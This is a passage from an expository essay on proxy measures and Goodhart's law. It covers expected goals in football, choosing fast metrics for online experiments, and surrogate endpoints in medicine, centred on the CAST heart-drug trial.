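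McKinley repeated the analysis in 2022 for the website American Soccer Analysis, with 14,608 games from the same five leagues since 2017/18 and 2,516 from Major League Soccer (MLS), the top North American league. Because a season has only 34 or 38 matches, McKinley shuffled the order of each team's games 1,000 times and plotted the average R² curves. xG was still the best predictor of future points, but its lead was smaller than in 2015, and the other shot-based measures were no longer clearly better than goals or points. All the measures did worse in MLS. McKinley also mentions a study of two Argentine seasons in which xG had no advantage.

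ElHabr extended the data to 2024, leaving out the season disrupted by Covid, and reported when each measure's R² first exceeded 0.5 in the five European leagues:

| Season so far | Match day, predicting future goal ratio | Match day, predicting future points per game |
|---|---|---|
| xG ratio | 9 | 13 |
| Goal ratio | 11 | 15 |
| Shots-on-target ratio | 12 | 16 |
| Points per game | 13 | 16 |
| Total shots ratio | never | never |

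xG is ahead of goals by two matches, which is useful to someone forecasting in the autumn but much less than the reputation of the 2015 result suggests. The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary. When ElHabr shuffled the games, only a handful of measures reached it, typically after 15 to 20 matches.

The total shots ratio leaves out the most, since it counts a shot from 35 yards the same as one from in front of an open goal. After one match it had the highest R² with future goals, at 0.187 compared with 0.182 for xG and 0.165 for goals, but these differences are tiny. As matches accumulate and the noise averages out, the missing information about shot quality clearly limits how well the ratio predicts future goals, and its R² never reaches 0.5.

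ElHabr also tested expected goals on target, a version of xG that adds some information about the finish by accounting for where the shot was heading and counting misses as zero. For teams, it predicted the rest of the season much less well than ordinary xG.

### Why leaving out the finish can improve the forecast

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an average team takes 12 shots a match, and the expected goals per shot have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over ten matches, its expected total is 12 goals. If shots arrive at random, the variance of its goal total is also 12.

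Chance variation in the number and quality of the team's shots contributes 120 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 2.4 to that variance. The remaining 9.6 comes from whether the shots go in. xG includes only the first part, so it removes 80% of the noise.

Suppose the chances that teams create vary with a standard deviation of 3 goals per ten matches (a variance of 9). If all teams finish equally well, the squared correlation with a team's true scoring rate is 9/(9 + 2.4) = 0.79 for xG and 9/(9 + 12) = 0.43 for goals. The squared correlations with future goals are both lower by the same factor, because future goals are noisy too, so xG still predicts them better.

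If some teams are better finishers, goals contain information that xG lacks. Let F be the variance of true finishing differences over ten matches, and suppose finishing is unrelated to the number and quality of chances. The squared correlations become

- for xG: 9² / ((9 + 2.4) × (9 + F))
- for goals: (9 + F) / (9 + F + 12).

The two forecasts are equally accurate when F is about 4.5, which is a standard deviation of 2.1 goals on an average of 12. Below that, the proxy that leaves out finishing makes the better forecast. Luck averages out further over a longer record, so smaller differences in finishing are enough to make the omission harmful. Over 40 matches, the break-even standard deviation falls to about 1.3 goals per ten matches. A forecaster could also combine both measures, giving goals a small weight, and with the right weights this would do at least as well as either alone.

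### Is finishing a skill?

For individual players, the usual measure of finishing is goals minus xG, but it repeats poorly from one season to the next. *Beyond Expected Goals* (Pipping-Gamón, Feng and Sabin, 2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton sports analytics group, found a season-to-season correlation of 0.12 for players in the English Premier League between 2022 and 2025. One reading is that finishing is mostly luck, though many players and coaches would find that absurd. *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (Davis and Robberechts, 2024) assumes that the skill exists and examines why goals minus xG fails to reveal it.

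Finishing skill is hard to detect partly because players take few shots. In the five big European leagues, only 9% of players who shoot take more than 50 shots in a season, and they score from about 11% of them. Davis and Robberechts trained an expected goals (xG) model on 43,110 shots and used it to simulate seasons for players with a known level of skill. Over 100 shots, a player who finishes 25% better than average scores 2.4 more goals than xG predicts on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Such a player has a 70% chance of beating xG in at least four seasons out of five. A player who finishes 10% better than average and takes 125 shots a season has a 42% chance of doing so.

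These simulations also help interpret the correlation of 0.12. At 100 shots a season, a 10% difference in finishing amounts to about one goal, while luck has a standard deviation of nearly three goals. The correlation between seasons would be about 0.12 if players' finishing ability had a standard deviation of 11%, or about 15% at 50 shots a season. The low correlation is therefore compatible with differences in skill that a club would care about, but it does not prove that they exist, because a model that omits something persistent about a player's shots would produce the same correlation.

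StatsBomb, a football data company, published a more general objection to judging a skill by whether it repeats. On this view, repeatability is a good aim but a bad method of analysis, because comparing one season with the next splits a sample that is already too small.

Davis and Robberechts' next explanation is that the total mixes different kinds of shots. Paul Pogba took 242 shots in open play over five Premier League seasons and scored 17 goals from an xG of 20.85, which looks like poor finishing. From 25 to 35 yards, however, he scored more than expected. Riyad Mahrez beat xG by 14.6 goals over the same period, but by only 9.0 after Davis and Robberechts removed 17 shots that deflected off another player. Separating the shots makes the comparison fairer but leaves even fewer in each group. Pogba's long-range record was informative only over all five seasons combined. Trying enough categories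 also risks finding a flattering one for almost anyone.

The xG model can also be biased. It should describe an average player, but good finishers take more shots and so have more influence on the data. To test this, Davis and Robberechts trained a model without Lionel Messi's shots, then added 4,000 simulated shots by a player who finished 25% better than average. Messi's career surplus over xG fell from 127.6 goals to 120.8, although his record had not changed.

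They then adjusted the model so that its probabilities were accurate within groups of players defined by position and how often they shoot. Messi had scored 375 goals from 1,862 open-play shots, against 247 expected under the ordinary model. With the groups weighted by their numbers of players, the expected total fell to 225, which raised his surplus by about 17%. In a test on the 2015/16 Premier League, the correction changed the size of players' surpluses but had little effect on their order. The bias is therefore a weak explanation for why the ranking of finishers changes so much from year to year, and the shortage of shots is a better one.

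More data per shot might help. *Miss It Like Messi* (Baron, Sandholtz and colleagues, 2023) gives credit for shots that miss, since a shot that passes just outside the post is better evidence of skill than one that goes into the crowd. Every shot then adds to the estimate of skill. An article in American Soccer Analysis' *The Replication Project* describes the resulting metrics as much more stable between seasons than goals minus xG.

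### Chances that never become shots

xG has another gap, which may matter more than the finish. It counts only shots, so a pass that a striker misses by inches in front of an open goal adds nothing. In a 2025 match between Real Madrid and Manchester City, a hopeful shot from 35 yards added about 0.03 to Real's xG, while a cross that three players almost reached added zero.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a measure called xG+. Using the positions of the ball and players in three Premier League seasons, they estimated the probability of a shot in the next second and multiplied it by the probability that the shot would score. They then combined these values over each spell of possession. One way to do this is to calculate the chance of at least one goal, which, unlike total xG, cannot exceed 1. In one attack by the American club Orlando City, four shots in five seconds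 had a total xG of 1.63, although the attack could produce only one goal. Treating the shots as independent gives a 0.91 chance of at least one goal.

In forecasts of team goals, xG+ lowered the mean squared error from 2.90 to 2.84. That is only about 2%, but xG+ beat ordinary xG on 69 or 70 of 114 match days, depending on how the values were combined. If the two were equally good, a result like that would occur about one time in a hundred.

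The difference is larger for players. The number of shots a player takes beyond what the model expects had a correlation of 0.63 between seasons, compared with 0.35 for goals beyond xG+ and 0.12 for goals beyond xG. The researchers conclude that good attackers' repeatable skill is mainly getting shots away, and Erling Haaland and Mohamed Salah are both near the top of their list. Some of the stability in shot numbers may reflect playing position, because the bottom of the list is mostly defenders and midfielders, who will probably shoot less than the model expects next season too. The paper does not separate skill from role, and it covers one league.

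Romano's thesis moves further from the shot by building a model from events across the whole match. That model was slightly better than xG at identifying the winner, and combining the two worked best. But the model used events from the full ninety minutes of each match, so the result is about explaining finished matches and leaves open how well the model would forecast future ones.

### What if clubs rewarded xG?

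None of these studies observed a club that paid or selected its players by xG. They analyse matches in which players were trying to score and win, so they provide no good evidence about what players would do if xG became their target.

The way analysts calculate xG suggests where players might reallocate their effort. Every shot, however poor, adds to a player's total. Suppose a player can shoot from 35 yards for 0.03 xG, or attempt a pass that has a one-in-five chance of giving a teammate a shot worth 0.30. The pass is worth 0.06 to the team, twice as much as the shot, but a player paid on personal xG would do better to shoot. That player would also gain nothing from practising finishing. Adding shot creation to the measure would not remove the problem. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues warn that totals based on the probability of a shot can reward a team for keeping the ball after the best moment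 to shoot has passed, and they advise caution in using these totals to evaluate players.

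## Online experiments: choosing a fast metric for a slow, noisy outcome

Online companies use proxies to make decisions thousands of times a year. Before changing its website, a company usually runs a randomised test that shows the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, these tests typically last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

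Purchases are also rare. If 2% of users buy something during a test, the company needs nearly 8 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% rise in that rate, from 2% to 2.02%. If half of all users click on a product, about 160,000 per group are enough to detect a 1% rise in the share who click.

The simplest proxy is the short-run version of the long-term outcome, and the workshop participants agreed that it is often hard to improve on. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. This proxy works less well when the outcome is an infrequent event like a travel booking. Companies then have to choose among earlier signs of interest, such as clicks, searches or items placed in a basket.

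### How past tests mix two covariances

Companies often choose a proxy using an archive of past tests. For each test, they estimate the effect of the change on each candidate proxy and on the long-term outcome. They then rank the candidates by how closely the two sets of effects correlate across tests.

Each estimated effect is the true effect plus a sampling error, which depends on who happened to land in which group. If the group that sees the new version contains more keen shoppers, both clicks and purchases will look higher even if the new version does nothing. The two errors are correlated because the company measures both metrics on the same customers. Across the archive,

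covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors.

The true-effect covariance shows whether changes that raise the proxy also raise the outcome. The sampling-error covariance reflects whether customers who are high on one metric are also high on the other. In each test, it equals the covariance between the two metrics across customers, divided by the number of customers in a group and summed over the two groups. It therefore shrinks as tests get larger, but not as more tests of the same size are added. Sigerson and colleagues point out that if analysts randomly reshuffle users between groups, so that no true effects exist, they will still find strong relationships between the estimated effects. Medical researchers make the same distinction between trial-level and patient-level association.

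### The clickbait objection

People who click more also tend to buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* to explain why analysts should remove the sampling-error covariance.

Suppose the true effects of a company's tests on clicks and purchases have a covariance of −1, and sampling error adds 2 to the observed covariance when each test has a million users. The company observes +1 and concludes that clicks are a good proxy. With four million users per test, sampling error adds only 0.5, so the company observes −0.5, which has the right sign. Running more tests with a million users each would only give a more precise estimate of +1.

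Bibaut and colleagues propose estimating the sampling-error covariance from the customer data and subtracting it. Having millions of users makes it easy to estimate precisely. They tried this on 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each test down to one million users, the slope relating long-term to short-term effects was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Subtraction typically removed about 63% of the error in the estimated covariance. The Netflix data therefore show that shared error can exaggerate a proxy's link with the outcome, but they are not evidence of a proxy whose true link is negative, like the one in the hypothetical clickbait example.

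### Why an exact correction can rank worse

Provenzano, of the online retailer Zalando, asked whether the subtraction also improves the ranking of candidates. It may not, as an example with two candidates shows:

| Covariance with the outcome | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Estimated effects | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

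A is the better proxy, and it ranks first with or without the subtraction. But the company has a limited number of tests, so its estimates of 2.0 and 1.2 are noisy. Subtracting the sampling-error covariance leaves that noise in place and shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2. If the gap has a standard error of 0.4, the company will rank A first about 98% of the time without the subtraction and 69% of the time with it. To reach 98% with the subtraction, it would need a standard error four times smaller, which takes 16 times as many tests.

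A third candidate, C, behaves more like clickbait, with a true-effect covariance of 0.2 and a sampling-error covariance of 1.2. Its total of 1.4 puts it above B, although B is the better proxy. With the same standard error, the company would rank B and C correctly 31% of the time without the subtraction and 93% of the time with it. More tests would make the uncorrected ranking even less likely to be right. Whether to subtract therefore depends partly on whether better candidates tend to have larger sampling-error covariances, as A does, or smaller ones.

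### What the Zalando study found

Provenzano examined this in an archive of 262 tests from one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers per group. The 69 candidate proxies were 14 single metrics and 55 combinations of them. The outcome was profit during the test and the following four weeks. Although this period is short for a long-term outcome, profit had an estimated reliability of only 0.104, the lowest of any metric in the archive. The median for the candidates was 0.759.

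To find out which candidates tracked profit, Provenzano measured the proxy on one random half of the customers in each test and profit on the other half, which avoids the shared error without any subtraction. The ranking of candidates by this method had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80) with a ranking by sampling-error correlation alone. Candidates that correlated with profit across customers also tended to have effects that tracked profit across tests, as with A and B.

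This evidence is weaker than it would be with 69 independent candidates, because the combinations reuse the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90. Across all 69, it was only 0.34 when Provenzano compared covariances instead of correlations.

Provenzano then simulated similar archives in which the true ranking was known, and gave every method the exact sampling-error covariances. The table shows each method's pair accuracy (the share of pairs it orders correctly) and its score in a later check on real tests.

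| Ranking method | Shared sampling error | Pair accuracy, 262 tests | Pair accuracy, unlimited tests | Score on real tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deming regression, which corrects for noise in the proxy | Kept | 85.4% | 92.8% | 0.29 |
| Plain correlation of estimated effects | Kept | 81.7% | 90.9% | 0.25 |
| Sampling-error correlation alone | Used as the score | 79.3% | About the same | 0.30 |
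| Deming regression that allows for correlated errors | Partly removed | 78.8% | 93.0% | 0.21 |
| Slope after subtraction | Removed | 73.0% | 93.5% | 0.21 |
| Slope after subtraction, rescaled by the proxy's true spread | Removed | 64.3% | 100% | 0.12 |
| Correlation after subtraction | Removed | 42.1% | 100% | 0.13 |

Every correction beats the plain correlation when tests are unlimited, but with 262 tests, the methods that remove the most shared error do worst. The last method scored 42.1% partly because Provenzano counted as wrong any pair the method could not order. To calculate a correlation, the method must divide by the estimated spread of true profit effects, and noise often makes that estimate unusable. Among the pairs it could order, it got about 68% right.

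The least biased method, a standard statistical model, overestimated the true correlations by only 0.006 on average, while the plain correlation underestimated them by 0.187. Yet the model ordered 72% of pairs of candidates correctly and found 35% of the true top five, compared with 82% and 67% for the plain correlation. A bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their order, but noise that differs between candidates does. That noise also made the model's typical error larger than the plain correlation's.

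The best method depends on how the company will use the ranking. The simpler Deming regression was best over all pairs, but it found only 52% of the true top five. A team drawing up a shortlist of five would have done better with the plain correlation.

For the check on real tests, Provenzano ranked the candidates on half of the archive and evaluated them on the other half. Provenzano assumed that a company launches a change whenever the proxy rises significantly, and used some customers to decide on each launch and the others to measure its effect on profit. A method's score is the rank correlation between its ranking of the candidates and the average profit effect of the launches each candidate would have triggered.

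The methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulation. Seven methods' differences in score from the plain correlation had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the simulated differences. No single difference was statistically significant, so the evidence comes from the overall pattern. The check also showed that deciding and evaluating on the same customers is misleading, since doing so raised the plain correlation's score from 0.25 to 0.56.

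### When subtraction starts to pay

Subtracting the shared error helps if that error carries no information about which candidates are good. But in the simulation, much of the plain correlation's accuracy came from the shared error. When Provenzano set the sampling-error covariance to zero, the plain correlation's pair accuracy fell from 82% to 60%, below every correction except the correlation after subtraction.

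Subtraction also helps when the outcome is reliable or the archive is large. At a reliability of 0.104, the slope after subtraction did not outperform the plain correlation even with 1,000 tests. Among the archive sizes Provenzano tried, it first outperformed the correlation at 1,000 tests when reliability was 0.373, at 262 when it was 0.60, and at 50 when it was 0.951. Reliability in Bibaut and colleagues' simulation was at least 0.976, so their success there is compatible with Provenzano's result.

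These thresholds depend on the archive. Tests with unusually large effects dominated this one, so for the median candidate the archive was equivalent to only about ten equally influential tests. The break-even size also depends on how closely the shared error agrees with the true ranking. In a simplified version of the model, it is about 605 tests if that agreement is measured with correlations, but about 151 if it is measured with covariances. The real archive has 262 tests, which is between the two, so the evidence against subtraction comes mainly from the fuller simulation and the check on real tests.

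### Combining several proxies

A company does not have to pick a single metric. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, looked for the best weighted average of several. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal).

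Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the sampling variance of the estimated effect on the proxy, and signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests.

According to this formula, the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose purchases have r = 0.8 and four times as much noise as signal, while clicks have r = 0.5 and a quarter as much noise as signal. Clicks have the higher quality, at 0.45 compared with 0.36 for purchases. With ten times as many users, the noise falls tenfold and purchases have the higher quality, at 0.68 compared with 0.49 for clicks. Leaving out the rare purchases therefore gives a better proxy only in the smaller test.

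Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their method on 307 past tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics. On held-out tests, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of combining the metrics and 0.26 for the best single metric. They assume that the true effects in old and new tests come from the same distribution, which they estimate by assuming it is normal and removing the shared error. Provenzano's results suggest that removing the error could make the results worse in a small, noisy archive, but Provenzano did not test Tripuraneni and colleagues' full model.

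Analysts can build a surrogate index without any past tests. They use records of ordinary users to predict the long-term outcome from short-term metrics, then apply the prediction to both groups in a new test. The standard method assumes that the change being tested affects the outcome only through the measured metrics. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, instead assume that the change acts through a hidden state, such as the customer's satisfaction, and that the metrics are noisy measurements of that state.

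Many poor metrics can then work better than a few. With a single hidden state and k equally noisy metrics, the index recovers a share k/(k + v) of the true effect, where v is the variance of each metric's noise divided by the variance of the state. If v is 4, one metric recovers 20% of the effect, six recover 60% and thirty recover 88%. Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, a penalised regression that keeps all the metrics. In simulations with five hidden states, its estimates improved with more metrics. Choosing only the ten metrics with the largest weights worked less well as the list of candidates grew, because a longer list contains more chance correlations.

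They also applied the method to a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. Their estimate of its effect on employment in the ninth year moved closer to the true figure as they added more quarters of data and more kinds of records.

Clickbait can break the assumption behind these indices. If a misleading headline raises clicks without making customers more satisfied, an index based on clicks will count the extra clicks as satisfaction unless it also includes metrics that reveal the difference, such as how quickly people leave the page. Another problem with ordinary user records is that people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month test of advertising on Pandora, a music service, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

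Most product changes also stay in place after the test ends, and early metrics can't fully capture their continuing effects on users. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the surrogate index to allow for this by projecting the short-term metrics forward one period at a time. In two tests on the messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts.

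A surrogate index can also look more precise than it is. When the metrics explain little of the variation in the outcome, the predicted values vary much less than real outcomes, so the confidence intervals are narrow. Sigerson and colleagues warn that these intervals don't account for any bias in the index.

### Does clickbait happen in practice?

In some long tests, ranking content for quality reduced activity at first but increased it later. Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important were the terms against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks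 but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

These cases support the mechanism in the clickbait example, though they compare early and late activity, not clicks and purchases. They also seem to be exceptions. Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely change sign, and that reversals are concentrated in a few areas such as content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. Microsoft researchers could not find a test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But published evidence is limited, and companies usually stop a test early if the change looks bad. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on an earlier workshop, reports strong evidence that ranking content by predicted engagement keeps more users, and that adding signals of quality keeps even more.

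Provenzano's archive supports the same conclusion, since the metrics that correlated with profit across customers were mostly good proxies across tests. This average result does not rule out individual changes that work like clickbait. A few such changes with modest effects would barely alter a covariance calculated over 262 tests, but a company that relied on the proxy would still launch them.

The risk grows once teams start trying to raise the proxy. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity after 7 days and activity after 60 days. A team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending every user a notification every seven days, but the figure would no longer predict activity after 60 days.

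## Medicine: heart drugs judged by heartbeat instead of survival

In medical trials, a surrogate endpoint is a proxy used in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for survival with cancer. The motive is much the same as in online tests, since deaths are often rare and take a long time to occur. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that the cost of trials that measure real outcomes is a powerful incentive to find designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. The classic failure of a surrogate endpoint involves drugs that steadied the heartbeats of people who had survived a heart attack.

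### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack damages the heart muscle, and many survivors then have extra beats that begin too early in the heart's lower chambers. These beats often cause few or no symptoms, but they predict a higher risk of death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that survivors with more than ten extra beats an hour had a fourfold higher death rate.

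ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, states that 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year. About half of these deaths were sudden, presumably from an arrhythmia (a failure of the heart's rhythm). It was plausible that extra beats sometimes set off the fatal rhythm, in which case suppressing them would save lives. Alternatively, scarred muscle might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, and the beats would only be a warning sign. Extra beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for how weakly the heart pumped, which was evidence against this second explanation but did not rule it out.

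Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, effectively suppressed abnormal heartbeats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although no trial had shown that they reduced deaths. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996).

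Earlier trials of similar drugs had found no survival benefit, but most were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides steadying the rhythm, so their success did not show that suppressing extra beats prevented deaths.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial, CAST, started in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients.

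According to BioLINCC's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a page from the institute's data archive, patients wore a portable heart recorder for at least 18 hours and qualified if they had six or more extra beats an hour and a weakened heart. Each patient then took the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that worked. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and whose runs of rapid extra beats fell by at least 90%, entered the randomised part of the trial, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking a drug or a placebo.

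Of the 2,309 patients who had started this process by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) passed and entered the randomised part. So the proxy had already improved in every patient whose survival the investigators compared.

They stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication of the results, counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final figures were similar:

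| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. If a tenth of the 200,000 Americans who took such drugs each year had faced the same extra risk, about 1,000 of them would have died from the treatment within ten months. Moricizine stayed in the trial until August 1991. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both stages, reports that it was stopped because there were too many heart deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little prospect of a long-term benefit.

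Doctors had little chance of noticing this harm in their own practice. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months, instead of 0.7 without them. The death rate of 8.3% also looked normal, because 8 to 15% of heart-attack survivors were expected to die within a year. Only the comparison with the placebo group showed that these patients should have done much better. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because the patients' risk of dying from arrhythmia was only moderate. Fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either.

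The investigators did not know how the drugs killed. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, attributes the excess deaths to scarred muscle and areas of the heart still short of blood. If so, the harm depends on the patient's heart as well as the drug. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the result for heart-attack survivors but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions.

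### The surrogate paradox

The case involves three causal routes:

- Drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths.
- Drug → other effects on the heart → more deaths.
- Heart damage → extra beats, and heart damage → deaths.

A recording of the heartbeat shows only the start of the first route. The second route is called the direct path because it bypasses the proxy. The third can make extra beats a good predictor of death even if suppressing them saves nobody. This is the causal type of Goodhart's law.

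Suppose that frequent extra beats raise a patient's risk of death from 2% to 8%, and that half of all patients have them. A drug stops them in four out of five of these patients, but it also kills 5% of everyone who takes it. For every 1,000 patients:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with frequent extra beats | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (8%) | 13 (13%) |
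| Patients with few extra beats | 500 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 10 (2%) | 63 (7%) |
| All deaths | 50 | 76 |

Suppressing the beats prevents 24 deaths, but the drug's direct effect causes 50, so 26 more people die. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy, a better proxy goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs as its example. The paradox can occur even when the proxy is a cause of the outcome, as in this example, where extra beats kill people and the drug suppresses those beats.

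If the beats were only a sign of scarring, the drug would prevent no deaths, the total would be 100, and even a very small direct harm would make the drug worse than no treatment. If the beats do cause deaths, the drug can kill up to 2.4% of patients before it does more harm than good.

CAST measured only the drugs' total effect, but its figures limit how large the effect of each path could have been. At the placebo group's rates, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died, 16 of them from arrhythmia. The drugs therefore killed about 37 patients through the direct path if suppressing the beats saved nobody, and about 53 if it prevented all 16 arrhythmic deaths.

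*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger in advance. They are whether the treatment might do harm directly, without acting through the proxy, whether something else might cause both the proxy and the outcome, and whether the treatment might change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. The third would apply if a drug suppressed extra beats only in patients whose beats were harmless. The answers depend on medical judgement, and doctors in the 1980s could easily have answered "probably not" to all three.

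*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three formal conditions that together rule out the paradox: a better proxy goes with a better outcome, the treatment improves the proxy across its whole range, and treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same proxy value. The example meets the first two but fails the third, since among patients with few extra beats, 7% die on the drug and 2% die without it. Checking the third condition requires counting deaths, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

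### Prentice's criteria and the proportion explained

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a valid surrogate as one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the four criteria that researchers use to check this:

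1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the proxy.
3. The proxy predicts the true outcome.
4. Once the proxy is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true outcome.

If Z is the treatment, the fourth criterion is f(Y | P, Z) = f(Y | P), where f is the probability distribution of the outcome. The third criterion is usually easy to establish, and extra heartbeats met it. The first is awkward to establish because a trial large enough to show an effect on deaths makes a surrogate largely unnecessary.

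A test of the fourth criterion can expose a bad surrogate but cannot confirm a good one, because too few deaths can hide a remaining effect of treatment. In the example above, each group would need about 270 patients with few extra beats for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between death rates of 7% and 2%. If the drug directly killed 1% of patients instead of 5%, each group would need about 3,800. A trial with 500 per group would then miss the harm about five times in six, and the proxy would seem to pass.

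*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains another difficulty, which arises when the proxy and the true outcome share a cause. Suppose again that extra beats are only a sign of scarring, and that the drug has no direct effect on survival. Patients with few extra beats on the drug now include 400 with scarred hearts, so 4.7% of all patients with few extra beats on the drug die, compared with 2% on placebo. The test correctly rejects the proxy, but a researcher could easily mistake the difference for direct harm.

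Because nobody can prove that the remaining effect is exactly zero, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers estimate how much of the effect the proxy accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (treatment effect after adjusting for the proxy / total treatment effect).

If a treatment saves ten lives per 1,000 patients, and the difference shrinks to two after adjustment, the proportion explained is 80%. Despite its name, this quantity can be below 0 or above 1. In the surrogate paradox example, the total effect is 26 extra deaths and the effect after adjustment is 50, so the proportion explained is 1 − 50/26 = −0.92. It is negative because the treatment affects deaths through two paths that have opposite effects.

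The estimate is also very imprecise. Buyse and Molenberghs used data from a trial of interferon for an eye disease, in which 190 patients took either the drug or a placebo. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart after six months could substitute for losing three lines after a year. The proportion explained was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients, the interval would still have been 0.22 to 0.75.

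Nearly half of these patients (86) lost three lines of vision, so the outcome was not rare. About the same number of patients died in CAST, out of 1,498. The interval is wide because the formula divides by the total treatment effect, which may be close to zero. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that the measure is useful only when the treatment has a massively significant effect on the true outcome, which is unusual.

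### Patient-level and trial-level association

They recommend separating two quantities that the proportion explained combines. The adjusted association measures how closely the proxy and the outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the proxy. When the proxy and the outcome are normally distributed and in standard units, the proportion explained is the adjusted association divided by the relative effect.

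In the eye trial, patients who lost two lines by six months had about 18.5 times the odds of losing three lines by one year (95% interval 8.9 to 38.8). The relative effect was 0.94, with an interval of 0.20 to 3.15. The trial gave clear evidence that the proxy predicted individual outcomes, but almost none about how well it predicted the effect of treatment, because its 190 patients provided 190 pairs of measurements but only one comparison of treatments.

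In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and three colleagues extended this approach to collections of trials. Patient-level association corresponds to the link across customers in online experiments, and trial-level association corresponds to the link across tests. A regulator judging a new drug needs the trial-level association.

Early HIV trials show that a treatment can improve a proxy without improving the true outcome. HIV destroys white blood cells called CD4 cells, and patients whose CD4 counts fall die sooner. Fleming and DeMets report a review of 16 major trials. CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, and in six of the eight in which it did not. Among these trials, a significant CD4 improvement therefore raised the chance that the treatment delayed AIDS or death from 50% to only 54%.

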